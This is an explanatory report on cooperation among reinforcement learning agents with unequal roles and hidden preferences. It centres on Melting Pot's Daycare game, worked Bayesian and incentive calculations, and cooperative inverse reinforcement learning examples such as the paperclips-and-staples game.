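# Cooperation between learning agents with unequal roles, abilities and hidden preferences

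## What makes roles unequal among learning agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number that scores the result, and it gradually shifts towards actions that have brought higher numbers. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each one's results depend on what the others do. Most research in the field has dealt with agents of a single kind, as Hu, Pu and colleagues note in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But much cooperation is unequal, as when a diner knows which dish she wants and a cook has the kitchen to make it in. This report is about learning agents in that kind of relationship.

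The usual mathematical model is the Markov game. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Michael Littman with introducing it to the field in 1994. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model for a single learner, to many players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a game with N players, a set of states S, a set of observations X and a set of actions A. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where every player stands and which trees carry fruit. Player i sees only its own observation O(s, i), which might cover just a small area around it. All players act at the same time, and a transition function turns the current state and their joint action into probabilities for the next state. A reward function assigns each player its own number.

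An agent learns a policy, a rule that maps everything it has observed and done so far to probabilities over its next action. Its return is the total reward it can expect over an episode, which is one complete play of the game.

If every other agent's policy stays fixed, the others are just part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. Once the others learn too, the problem keeps changing. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. One player drifts towards paper, the other learns to answer with scissors, the first adjusts in turn, and this may continue indefinitely. The standard proofs that a single learner will settle on a good policy no longer apply,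 because they assume an environment whose rules don't change. According to the overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that learn as if they were alone may never settle, although in practice they can do tolerably well. A similar problem arises in cooperation. A gesture that means "fetch me that one" is useful only once the partner has learned to respond, but the partner has no reason to learn the response until the gesture is reliable.

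### Ability, knowledge and pay

Two players can be unequal in what they can do, in what they know, and in what earns them reward.

Agents can differ in ability. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a test suite that includes Collaborative Cooking: Forced, a game in which a counter divides the kitchen. One cook can reach the tomatoes and plates while the other can reach the pots and the serving point, so neither can serve a dish alone. The counter gives each cook different affordances, the actions that the environment makes possible for that player. Agents with different abilities can still receive the same reward. In Overcooked, the cooking game that inspired this one, a delivered dish rewards all players equally.

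Two cooks who can do all the same tasks still have unequal roles if only one of them sees the order. Both benefit from making the right dish, but the other cook has to work out what it is. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, rebuilt Overcooked to include this kind of information gap. In one of its kitchens, which *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses as a test, the cook who can't see the order must infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot.

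In Bach or Stravinsky, an old game theory example that Melting Pot also includes, the two players differ only in their payoffs. Each player chooses a composer, and both earn nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, the Bach fan earns 3 and the Stravinsky fan earns 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are swapped.

Agents in unequal roles can receive different rewards for the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first serves one year and the second six. Some training methods encourage cooperation by penalising gaps between agents' rewards, assuming that a gap is a sign of selfishness. But here the second prisoner can shrink the gap from five years to two by betraying a partner who cooperates.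 Demir and colleagues found that such methods wrongly reward defection in unequal versions of standard games. Their fix includes rescaling each player's outcomes to that player's own range before comparing them, so that the two cooperating prisoners both score 0.67.

Some environments combine these inequalities. In Melting Pot's Fruit Market, apple farmers harvest apples more easily but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true for banana farmers. Trade is worthwhile because the farmers differ in both ability and reward. In Hidden Agenda, four crewmates gather gems while one impostor tries to stop them. Only the impostor knows everyone's role, and only the impostor has a beam that freezes opponents. Its reward is the negative of the crewmates' reward.

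Hu and colleagues formalize similar distinctions. In their scheme, two agents may differ in what they observe, in how their states and actions affect the rest of the world, and in their objectives. These differences correspond closely to knowledge, ability and reward. Agents may also differ in how the world affects their own states, and in their policies. Agents often develop differences in policy through learning, whereas differences in the game's rules exist before learning starts.

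Hidden preferences are the kind of unequal knowledge that matters most for helping. A hidden preference is a fact about what one player values that its partner cannot observe directly. The informed player knows the preference or goal, while the helper can act on it but does not know what it is.

### How Melting Pot defines a role

Melting Pot's first release, in 2021, already had some unequal games. Its version of Bach or Stravinsky gave the players different rewards, and one of its kitchens had a counter that players could not cross. But the release fully supported only symmetric games. Its formal definition gave all players the same observation space X and action space A, so no player could have a kind of sensor or a set of moves that the others lacked.

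The testing procedure also penalised specialists. It drew policies independently from the trained population and put any of them in any position. In a two-player game, a population of one specialist cook and one specialist waiter would have fielded two cooks or two waiters half the time. Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted generalists who could divide up the labour during play.

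Agapiou and colleagues removed both obstacles by adding roles. Each game has a set of allowed roles, and an agent's role r determines its observation space X_r and action space A_r. In Melting Pot, a substrate is a game's map, objects and physics, without the agents. A substrate factory F takes a list of roles, r = (r_1, …, r_N), and returns a game with a position for each entry. For example, a list of four crewmates and an impostor produces the five-player game Hidden Agenda. Trained policies now also depend on role, so an agent trained as an impostor fills the impostor's position.

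The definition leaves out reward, but in practice Melting Pot uses roles to set that too. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, payoffs distinguish the "bach fan" role from the "stravinsky fan" role. It therefore makes sense to define a role a little more broadly, as a position that fixes what its holder can observe and do, and often what earns it reward.

### Shared, coupled and independent rewards

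The relationship between the players' rewards determines whether a helper gains by helping. Under a shared reward, all players receive the same number at every step. Independent rewards depend only on each player's own results. Coupled rewards differ between players, but each player's reward depends on how the other players do.

Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot game, combines several ways of distributing reward. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all players, and a blue one gives 3, split equally among everyone except the eater. With five players, the eater gets 0.4 from a green mushroom and nothing directly from a blue one, which gives each of the other four 0.75. Rewards can also be coupled so that one player's gain harms another. In Coins, a two-player game, picking up a coin of the partner's colour earns a player 1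 and lowers the partner's reward by 2.

Players can share a reward without being interchangeable. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a very small example in which two players each pick 0 or 1, and both receive the number the first one picked. Their interests are identical, but only the first player's choice affects the reward. Players with independent rewards can also affect each other, for example when one eats the last apple and leaves none for the rest.

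Experimenters can also impose sharing only during training, by having every agent learn from the group's average reward instead of its own. This method, called prosocial training, changes what the agents learn but not the rules of the game.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

A helper that cannot see its partner's goal can still hold a belief, a probability for each goal the partner might have. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision of that belief after an observed action a:

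P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

Here P(g) is the probability of goal g before the action, P(a | g) is the probability that a partner with that goal would take action a, and the sum is over all possible goals g′.

In the earlier kitchen example, only one cook sees the order, which is equally likely to be onion soup or tomato soup. With an onion order, that cook walks to the left-hand shelf first 80 per cent of the time. With a tomato order, the cook does so 30 per cent of the time, because the plates are there as well. When the helper sees the cook walk left first, the probability of onion soup rises from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. A second trip to the left raises it to about 0.88, if the same percentages apply and the trips are independent given the order. If the cook went left equally often with either order, the helper would learn nothing about the order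 from seeing it.

If the right soup earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10, a helper that starts on onion soup immediately can expect 0 points. After watching one trip it can expect about 4.5, and after two about 7.5. Watching longer therefore helps until the delay loses more points than the added certainty gains.

The term P(a | g) is awkward because it describes the partner's policy, which changes while the partner is still learning. A new partner may have entirely different habits. The helper's trained network may not compute anything like Bayes' rule, and the rule is used here as a standard for how much the helper could have inferred.

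Gessler and colleagues show how far learned behaviour can fall short of the standard. In their Button Game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Whichever button Alice presses, Bob can identify the animal with certainty from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. The researchers trained ten pairs of agents separately. The pairs succeeded with their original partners but failed when partners were swapped, because each pair had become used to particular buttons and could not handle bulbs it had rarely or never seen. A Bob trained against random presses scored perfectly with every Alice.

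### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Cross-play tests agents by swapping partners between separately trained pairs. Melting Pot tests agents, called the focal population, alongside a background population trained in advance. Each test scenario combines a substrate with a background population and, in the newer release, a list of roles. Developers may train their agents on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the test and cannot continue training there.

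The main measure is the focal per-capita return, which is the mean return of the focal players, excluding the background players. In a two-player game with one focal player, that mean is the focal player's own return. A focal player that helps its partner therefore gets credit only to the extent that helping also raises its own return. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the background players' return as a secondary measure, which would record the benefit to the partner.

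Raw returns differ enormously between games, so the designers rescale them:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest and highest scores come from the agents that took the test. Two special agents provide rough reference points. One acts at random and should score near 0. The other, called the exploiter, trains for a billion steps on the test scenario itself, seeking only its own reward, and should score near 1.

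This often works, with some odd exceptions. In one set of kitchen tests, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks. In Coins, the random agent does so badly that all the trained agents get high scores, although none of them learned to cooperate. A score of 0.8 places an agent between the worst and best performers on a test, and may be a poor measure of how close it came to the best possible result.

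### What unequal roles make difficult

Unequal ability makes help useful. When only ability differs, as with the two cooks on either side of a counter, the problem is mostly one of timing and handing things over. Cooperation gets harder when knowledge and rewards differ too. A helper that cannot observe the goal has to infer it from whatever its partner happens to do, which takes time away from helping. The informed player has to convey what it wants, using only the actions the game allows, to a partner that may not yet have learned to read them. When rewards differ, the helper also needs a reason to help, since it could spend the time eating its own fruit instead of fetching somebody else's. An assistance game provides that reason by giving both players the same reward, though only one knows the reward function. Daycare, the Melting Pot game in which a parent can reach fruit that only the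 child can tell apart, does not build in a reason for the parent to help.

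## What does the parent-and-child fruit game test, and what has it shown?

Daycare is a game for two players, a parent and a child, in a yard where red and yellow fruit grows on trees and shrubs. Agapiou and colleagues designed it to test both whether the parent can use its longer reach to help the child and whether the child can communicate to the parent which fruit it can eat. They liken the game to an assistance game, but note that the two players' rewards are strongly coupled and not exactly equal.

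### The rules

The parent can pick fruit from both trees and shrubs. It can digest both kinds of fruit and earns the same reward for each, but they look identical to it. The child can tell the fruits apart and can eat only one kind. It is too short to pick from trees. Trees and shrubs look the same height to the child, so it learns which is which only by trying to pick from them.

If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps. The parent can keep eating during the tantrum but earns nothing for it. Both players can always see the child's hunger level, which is how long it has been since the child last ate.

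According to *Daycare*, the documentation page for a version of the game rewritten for the PettingZoo software library, each attempt by the child to pick fruit from a shrub succeeds with a probability of 0.3. Its attempts on trees always fail, while the parent's attempts always succeed on both. The players have nine actions: doing nothing, stepping in four directions, turning left or right, eating, and one action that either grasps a fruit or drops it. None of these sends a message, and the closest the child can come to pointing is trying to pick a fruit. To feed the child from a tree, the parent has to walk to the tree, grasp a fruit, carry it over and drop it where the child can get it.

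Neither player sees the whole yard, which works out at 13 by 20 cells from the port's picture of it. In Melting Pot a player normally sees 11 by 11 cells, covering nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to each side. A parent facing the right way can therefore see much of the yard, but a parent with its back to the child will usually miss what the child is doing.

### What the parent doesn't know

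The published descriptions disagree about whether the child's preference ever changes. In the port, where the fruits are apples and bananas, the child always eats bananas, and the parent sees every banana as an apple. Toledo and Prorok (2024) trained agents on the original game and write in *CoDreamer* that the preference can change between episodes. Agapiou and colleagues say only that the child can eat one kind of fruit. The only evidence for a fixed preference is therefore the port, and settling the question would require DeepMind's original code.

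Whether the child's taste is fixed makes little difference to the parent. Even if the parent has learned that this child eats bananas, it can't tell which plants bear them, because all the fruit in the yard looks identical. The hidden fact is then about the plants, but it still counts as a hidden preference because the parent can't observe which of the fruits the child values.

This limits how much the parent can learn from a single gesture. If the two kinds of fruit are scattered at random, a child that reaches for the fruit on one tree tells the parent only about that tree, not the one next to it. The parent has to learn about each plant separately and remember where it stands. According to the port's *Daycare* page, successful coordination often depends on conventions about location.

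The child's taste would matter more if it changed, because the child would then need to take account of its current preference in every episode. With a fixed taste, it could learn during training to always head for bananas.

### When helping pays

Every step that the parent spends fetching fruit for the child is a step in which it could have been feeding itself. In return, it avoids tantrums. A rough calculation shows how the two compare, if we assume that:

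- the child can't feed itself at all;
- one fruit resets its hunger level to zero;
- the parent eats at a steady rate whenever it isn't helping;
- the yard never runs short of fruit.

A parent that ignores this child earns for 200 steps and then earns nothing for 100, so it earns in two thirds of all steps. A parent that spends h out of every 200 steps on feeding the child has no tantrums to sit through, and earns in (200 − h)/200 of all steps. Helping pays when

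(200 − h)/200 > 2/3, which means h < 66.7.

The parent therefore benefits from keeping the child fed if this takes fewer than about 67 of every 200 steps. That seems easy enough in a yard of 13 by 20 cells, provided the parent knows which fruit to fetch. Suppose a delivery takes 40 steps and half the plants bear the wrong fruit. A parent that picks plants at random will need two deliveries on average, or 80 steps, and would do better to ignore the child. If the child can show it the right plant, one delivery is enough and the parent benefits from helping. (This ignores the fact that the parent can eat the rejected fruit.) A parent that can't understand its child may therefore have no selfish reason to help it, so the two problems in the game are connected.

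The agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained had a weaker incentive than this. Like most reinforcement learning agents, they discounted the future, counting a reward as worth 0.99 times as much for each step they had to wait for it. A reward 200 steps away then counts for only 0.13 of its face value. The cost of helping comes immediately, while the benefit, 100 steps of uninterrupted earning, comes afterwards. With discounting, helping pays when

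(1 − 0.99^(200 − h)) / (1 − 0.99^200) > (1 − 0.99^200) / (1 − 0.99^300),

and the limit drops from about 67 steps to about 45.

The calculation changes again if the child can partly feed itself. If an ignored child would go hungry in only half of its 200-step stretches, an indifferent parent would earn, on average, in 200 of every 250 steps. A parent that helps in every stretch, needed or not, should then spend no more than 40 steps each time. A parent that watches the hunger level and helps only when a tantrum is coming can spend up to 80 steps per rescue. This calculation ignores discounting and assumes that the parent can judge in time whether the child will manage by itself.

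None of this gives the parent a reason to keep the child well fed. The child gains from every fruit it eats, but one fruit every 200 steps is enough to keep the parent earning. A parent that acts perfectly in its own interest will let the child get hungry and then step in just before the tantrum.

### Should the child persist or move on?

A child that has failed to pick a fruit can't be sure why. It may be at a tree, where it will never succeed, or it may have been unlucky at a shrub. Suppose that half the plants bearing its fruit are trees. Using the port's success rate of 0.3, a child at a shrub fails with a probability of 0.7 on each attempt, and a child at a tree always fails. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the plant is a tree after n failures:

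P(tree | n failures) = 1 / (1 + 0.7^n)

| Failed attempts | Probability that the plant is a tree | Probability that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

After five failures at the same plant, another attempt there has a 4 per cent chance of success, compared with 15 per cent at a plant the child hasn't tried. A single success at a plant would prove that it is a shrub.

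When a child should leave a plant depends on how far away the next one is. If an attempt takes one step and suitable plants are five steps apart, a child working alone gets its first fruit soonest by leaving each plant after five failures. This takes about 21 steps on average, including the walking. If the plants are ten steps apart, it should leave after seven failures, and the average rises to about 33 steps.

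With a helpful parent nearby, the same evidence can be a reason to stay. Five failures make it likely that the child is at a tree, where it needs the parent's reach. By continuing to try, the child also keeps showing the parent where the fruit is. It should stay if it expects the parent to deliver the fruit sooner than it could find some elsewhere, which would take about 21 steps in the example with closely spaced plants. If the parent isn't going to come, staying wastes time, so the child has to judge whether the parent will help as well as whether the plant is a tree.

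Unlike the child, the parent can presumably tell trees from shrubs, since the rules restrict only the child's view of their height. It therefore knows, without seeing repeated failures, that the child can't get fruit from a tree. By watching the child reach for a fruit, it can instead learn whether the child could eat it. One attempt is enough if the child only ever reaches for fruit it can eat, but the parent learns nothing if the child is still learning and grabs at everything.

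Whether the child needs its parent depends largely on the proportion of plants that are trees. If half are, as assumed, a sensible child would almost never go 200 steps without food, and a selfish parent could safely leave it alone. If nine in ten plants bearing the child's fruit were trees, again five steps apart, the child would need nearly 120 steps on average to get a fruit by itself, even with the best strategy, and would hit the 200-step limit about one time in six.

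### Four tests with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot has four test scenarios for Daycare, two for the child and two for the parent, each with a bot as the partner.

In one of the child's tests, the bot plays a helpful parent. It follows the child, picks whatever fruit the child has tried to pick, and drops it for the child, never leaving to feed itself. The child has to discover that reaching for the right fruit gets it that fruit even when its own attempt fails. This isolates the child's ability to direct a willing helper, in about the easiest form possible, because the bot is always close by and always responds.

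The child's other test pairs it with an unhelpful parent, a bot that picks and eats fruit only for itself, even though it earns nothing during the child's tantrums. The child should stop expecting help and live off the shrubs. It does best if it quickly identifies them by how easily they yield fruit and plans a route between them. A child with a fixed habit is likely to do badly in one of the two tests. One that always waits for help will starve beside the unhelpful parent, and one that never waits will miss fruit that the helpful parent would have picked for it.

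The parent's tests have the same design. In one, the bot is a child that reaches only for fruit it can eat, and keeps trying until it succeeds. This eventually works at a shrub, but at a tree the bot is likely to stay stuck until the parent comes or the tantrum starts. The parent has to recognise that the child is stuck and fetch the fruit, while still finding time to eat. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring whether an agent can read a partner's need from its behaviour and act on it.

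The remaining bot is an independent child. It also tries to pick from trees, because it can't tell them from shrubs, but it soon gives up and goes elsewhere. A good parent leaves this child alone most of the time and helps only when it is about to go hungry. The parent can decide when to help mostly from the child's hunger level.

The scoring makes the parent's results harder to interpret. Only the focal player's return counts, so the child's meals affect the parent's score only by preventing tantrums. A parent that ignores the independent child might still do well, because that child mostly feeds itself. Even with the persistent child, a parent loses little by delivering one fruit every 200 steps and keeping the rest. The child's return would distinguish a generous parent from one that does the minimum.

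### What the baseline agents learned

Agapiou and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on Daycare, each for a billion steps and in three separate runs. Each run produced one parent and one child, which played only with each other before the tests, so they could easily have picked up habits that worked only with that partner.

The simplest agent, called ACB (for actor-critic baseline), has one component that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates how much reward will follow. It also has a memory, which a Daycare parent would need to keep track of plants it can't tell apart by sight. V-MPO uses the same network with a different learning rule. Only the third agent, OPRE, was designed specifically for games with several players. It chooses among 16 broad behaviours, or options, before choosing individual actions.

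OPRE's critic can see the other player's observations, and a penalty in training discourages the agent's choice of options from drifting away from the critic's. In Daycare, the parent's critic can therefore see the fruits in different colours, as the child does, while the parent sees only identical fruit. The penalty gives the parent some pressure to behave as if it knew more, which it could do only by picking up clues from the child or from memory. The published text doesn't establish whether this helped in Daycare.

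The researchers also trained prosocial variants, which learn from the average reward. In Daycare, this means the parent is rewarded in training for every fruit the child eats, though those fruits add nothing directly to the parent's test score.

Agapiou and colleagues present their Daycare results only in charts, which show average scores over the four tests and a set of learning curves. They don't give the scores or discuss the results in the text, so readers can't tell from the text alone which agent did best at Daycare or by how much. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, the suite's software page, directs readers to an evaluation notebook for the results behind the charts.

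It does support a few weaker conclusions. Agapiou and colleagues list the groups of games in which every trained agent scored close to random, and Daycare isn't among them. They write that in most other cases the agents beat the random level but left significant room for improvement. Their list of tests in which the exploiter did no better than random doesn't include any Daycare tests either, so the scoring scale seems to have worked as intended for this game. They also don't include Daycare in their examples of games where prosocial agents did better, though they don't claim the examples are complete.

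Even an exact average over the four tests would be a poor measure of helping. Two of the four, the unhelpful parent and the independent child, mainly reward an agent for looking after itself. A pair could earn a respectable average with a child that is good at finding shrubs and a parent that is good at eating. Evidence of learned help would have to come from the other two tests, scored separately, and ideally from how much the persistent child got to eat. Agapiou and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the baselines. They didn't tune the agents carefully for each game, and they present the scores as a rough indication of how off-the-shelf methods perform.

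### CoDreamer's shared reward and learned channel

Toledo and Prorok instead tested the game with agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practise inside it. This lets the agents learn from far less experience. The study used 500,000 steps, one two-thousandth of what the Melting Pot baselines received. It compared three systems. In IDreamer, each agent uses the world model without communicating. CoDreamer adds a channel through which nearby agents exchange information. IPPO, the baseline, is a standard method that learns directly from experience, without a world model or a channel.

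The researchers tested these systems on four Melting Pot games: Daycare, a mining game and two of the cooking games. They trained each system four times on each game. In every game, they replaced the players' separate rewards with their sum.

That change largely removes the question of why the parent would help, because the parent no longer has an interest of its own that could conflict with the child's. But the parent can still raise the total without taking much care of the child, because a fruit is worth the same whichever player eats it. In the earlier calculation, the child's fruit now counts as a gain, so the most time worth spending on one delivery rises by however long the parent takes to find and eat a fruit itself. If that is 20 steps, the limit rises from about 67 steps to about 87. A high total could come from two well-fed players or from a parent that eats a lot and a child that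 gets just enough, so we can't tell from the total alone how well the child is fed.

The channel makes the child's task much easier. At each step, agents within range pass each other lists of numbers from their networks' internal states. The child's network processes an image in which the two fruits look different, so it can pass information about which plant bears which fruit directly to the parent. The child doesn't have to reach for a fruit and rely on the parent to interpret its behaviour. Training shapes the channel along with everything else, so the players also never face a signal that one of them hasn't learned to interpret.

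Across the four games combined, CoDreamer outperformed IDreamer, and both did much better than IPPO. Toledo and Prorok scaled the scores in each game so that the lowest return they observed was 0 and the highest was 1. CoDreamer scored close to 1 in four of its 16 runs, but those four could all have come from one game, which may not have been Daycare.

The researchers report almost nothing for Daycare separately, but they do give the range of returns, from 0 to 189. They also say that IPPO never scored above 0.1 on any game, which puts its Daycare return at about 19 or less. So at least one of the systems with a world model did far better at Daycare than the baseline. Its parent might have learned to feed the child, but learning to find and eat fruit from pixels in so few steps would also produce a large gap.

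CoDreamer's agents communicate inside the world model, to improve its predictions, and again when they choose actions. In a further experiment, Toledo and Prorok kept only the communication inside the world model. The pooled scores were slightly lower, but the difference was within the statistical uncertainty, so much of the benefit of communication may have come from better predictions of the game in general. Toledo and Prorok didn't examine what the child's network transmits, or whether it changes which tree the parent goes to.

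The researchers also left out Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar partners because they were interested in cooperation between agents that had trained together. The study is weak evidence about what Daycare was designed to test, because its agents had no conflict of interest and had a much better means of communication than the game provides.

### Softmax's version, where the parent lives off the child's meals

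Softmax's *Daycare* is an online league, running in 2026, in which people enter AI policies to play a version of the game. In both versions, the child can't reach the tall trees, the game never shows the parent what the child prefers, and the players have no explicit way to communicate. In *Daycare*, however, the parent earns a reward only when the child eats.

In Melting Pot's version, the parent can earn more reward by doing something other than helping, so it helps only if it would lose even more to the child's tantrums. In Softmax's version, the parent has no other source of reward and loses nothing by spending time helping. The limit of 67 steps therefore no longer applies, and the parent no longer has a reason to stop at one fruit every 200 steps. If the child also earns its reward by eating, the two players have the same goal and the game comes close to an assistance game, though the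 parent still has to find out what the child wants.

The rule as Softmax states it rewards the parent when the child eats, regardless of how the child got the fruit. If the child can pick some of its own food, a parent that stands still will be rewarded too. Showing that a parent helped would require comparing how much the child ate with how much it would have eaten alone.

The league ranks its entrants by a matchmaking rating, which changes with the result of each game. In one snapshot, seven entrants had ratings between about 998 and 1,003, less than five points apart. Softmax's league page doesn't explain how the rating converts into a chance of winning. On the Elo scale used in chess, a five-point advantage corresponds to winning 50.7 per cent of games. If the league's ratings work similarly, it would take more than 18,000 games between the top and bottom entrants to detect such a small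 advantage reliably. The snapshot shows 21 recent games across all entrants. The leader had held first place for 226 rounds, which may reflect a small but real advantage or just ratings that hardly change.

A rating also measures entrants only against each other. Seven policies would get similar ratings whether they all inferred the child's preferences well or all ignored the child. To tell these cases apart, the league would need a fixed baseline, such as a parent that picks fruit at random or one that can see what the child likes.

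## How should a helper act when only its partner knows the goal?

In an assistance game, two players receive the same reward but only one of them knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model its standard form. They call the informed player the human and the helper the robot. The game consists of:

- a set S of world states, which both players can see;
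- two sets of actions, A^H for the human and A^R for the robot;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of reward parameters, where each θ is one version of what the human might want;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the same for both players;
- a probability distribution P₀ over starting states and values of θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

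The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀, and θ then stays fixed. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At every step, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected return, averaged over the possible values of θ.

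The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, but the human gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, because a robot that knows θ earns more for both of them. In Daycare, a similar game with coupled rewards, the parent gains from learning only to the extent that it needs the child to be fed.

Some researchers use the term "assistance game" more broadly. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the 2016 model as a formal version of one class of assistance games.

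### Earlier models with a hidden goal

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already treated a person's goal as the hidden part of a planning problem in their 2007 paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They built on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent can't see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* introduced a narrower model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the helper can see everything except the goal.

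The fullest account is the journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), also called *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to reach, and then takes turns with the helper, which may do nothing on its turn. The person follows a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, that gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. The helper treats the person as part of the environment and faces one of several ordinary decision problems, but doesn't know which.

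Even this restricted problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general. But Fern and colleagues point out that their proof relies on strange cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

In an easier version of the problem, the helper guesses each of the person's actions in advance and prepares it. A right guess earns a bonus of 1, and a wrong one does no harm. A helper that always makes the most probable guess loses little compared with one that knows the goal. For example, suppose the goal fully determines the person's actions. When the helper guesses wrong, it had given the person's actual action a probability of at most one half, so it can now rule out goals that held at least half of its belief. With eight equally likely goals, it can make at most three mistakes.

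In these models the person cannot teach the helper, because her policy stays the same however the helper interprets it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled her as a player who can take the helper into account when choosing her actions.

They were also responding to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. A robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from a coffee drinker would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to maximise her reward. These methods also assume that she acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee quickly is a poor way to show a robot where the spare supplies are.

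### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. Stuart Russell, a co-author, later used the game in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to both players and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

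The robot moves last, so it only has to maximise its expected reward. Because the reward is linear in θ, only the mean of the robot's belief, m, matters. The expected reward is 90m for making paperclips, 90(1 − m) for making staples, and 50 for making 50 of each. The robot should therefore make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the human acts as if she were alone. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − θ). She therefore makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. At exactly 0.5 all three options are worth the same, so only then might she make one of each. If the robot knows she acts this way, it makes 90 more paperclips when she makes two paperclips, 90 more staples when she makes two staples, and 50 more of each when she makes one of each.

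But given those replies, the human can do better, because her choice also settles what the robot makes. Over both moves, her options are worth:

- two paperclips, then 90 more: 92θ
- one of each, then 50 of each: 1 + 50 = 51
- two staples, then 90 more: 92(1 − θ)

She should make two paperclips when 92θ > 51, which means θ > 51/92, or about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446, and one of each in between.

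Her choices now carry slightly different information, so we need to check that the robot's replies are still the best ones.

| Human makes | What the robot learns about θ | Mean of its belief | 90 paperclips | 50 of each | 90 staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | above 0.554 | 0.777 | **69.9** | 50 | 20.1 |
| One of each | 0.446 to 0.554 | 0.500 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| Two staples | below 0.446 | 0.223 | 20.1 | 50 | **69.9** |

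Neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A human with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so she gives up 0.02 on her own move by making one of each. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds very little in this game. If the robot ignored the human and always made 50 of each, the pair would earn 51.5. If the human acts as though alone and the robot draws the right conclusion, they earn 69. If she teaches by using the new thresholds, they earn about 69.27, and even a robot that could see θ would raise this only to 69.28. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the robot's inference. Teaching matters only when the human is close to indifferent, where it can add as much as 5 points.

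The players also need to agree on what the actions mean. Suppose they use a backwards code, in which the human makes two staples to request paperclips and two paperclips to request staples. With suitable thresholds, neither player would gain by being the only one to abandon this code, and it earns about 68.28 points on average, only about a point less than the direct code. But the players can do badly if they use different codes. If a human who cares only about paperclips makes two of them, a robot using the backwards code makes 90 staples, and together they earn 2 points out of a possible 92.

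### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a larger task with a simulated human. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then starts from a random position and must earn as much reward as it can on its own. Rewards vary smoothly over the grid and depend on how much the human values being near each of several points. Both players know where the points are, but only the human knows their values, which can be negative.

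The researchers compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert demonstration earns as much as possible while the human is in control. In the example they show, it goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive demonstration chooses a path τ that maximises

reward along τ − η × (distance between φ(τ) and φ_θ)²

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point, φ_θ is the pattern the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets how much reward to give up for clarity. In the example, this path visits both areas of high reward, and the map the robot infers is much closer to the true one.

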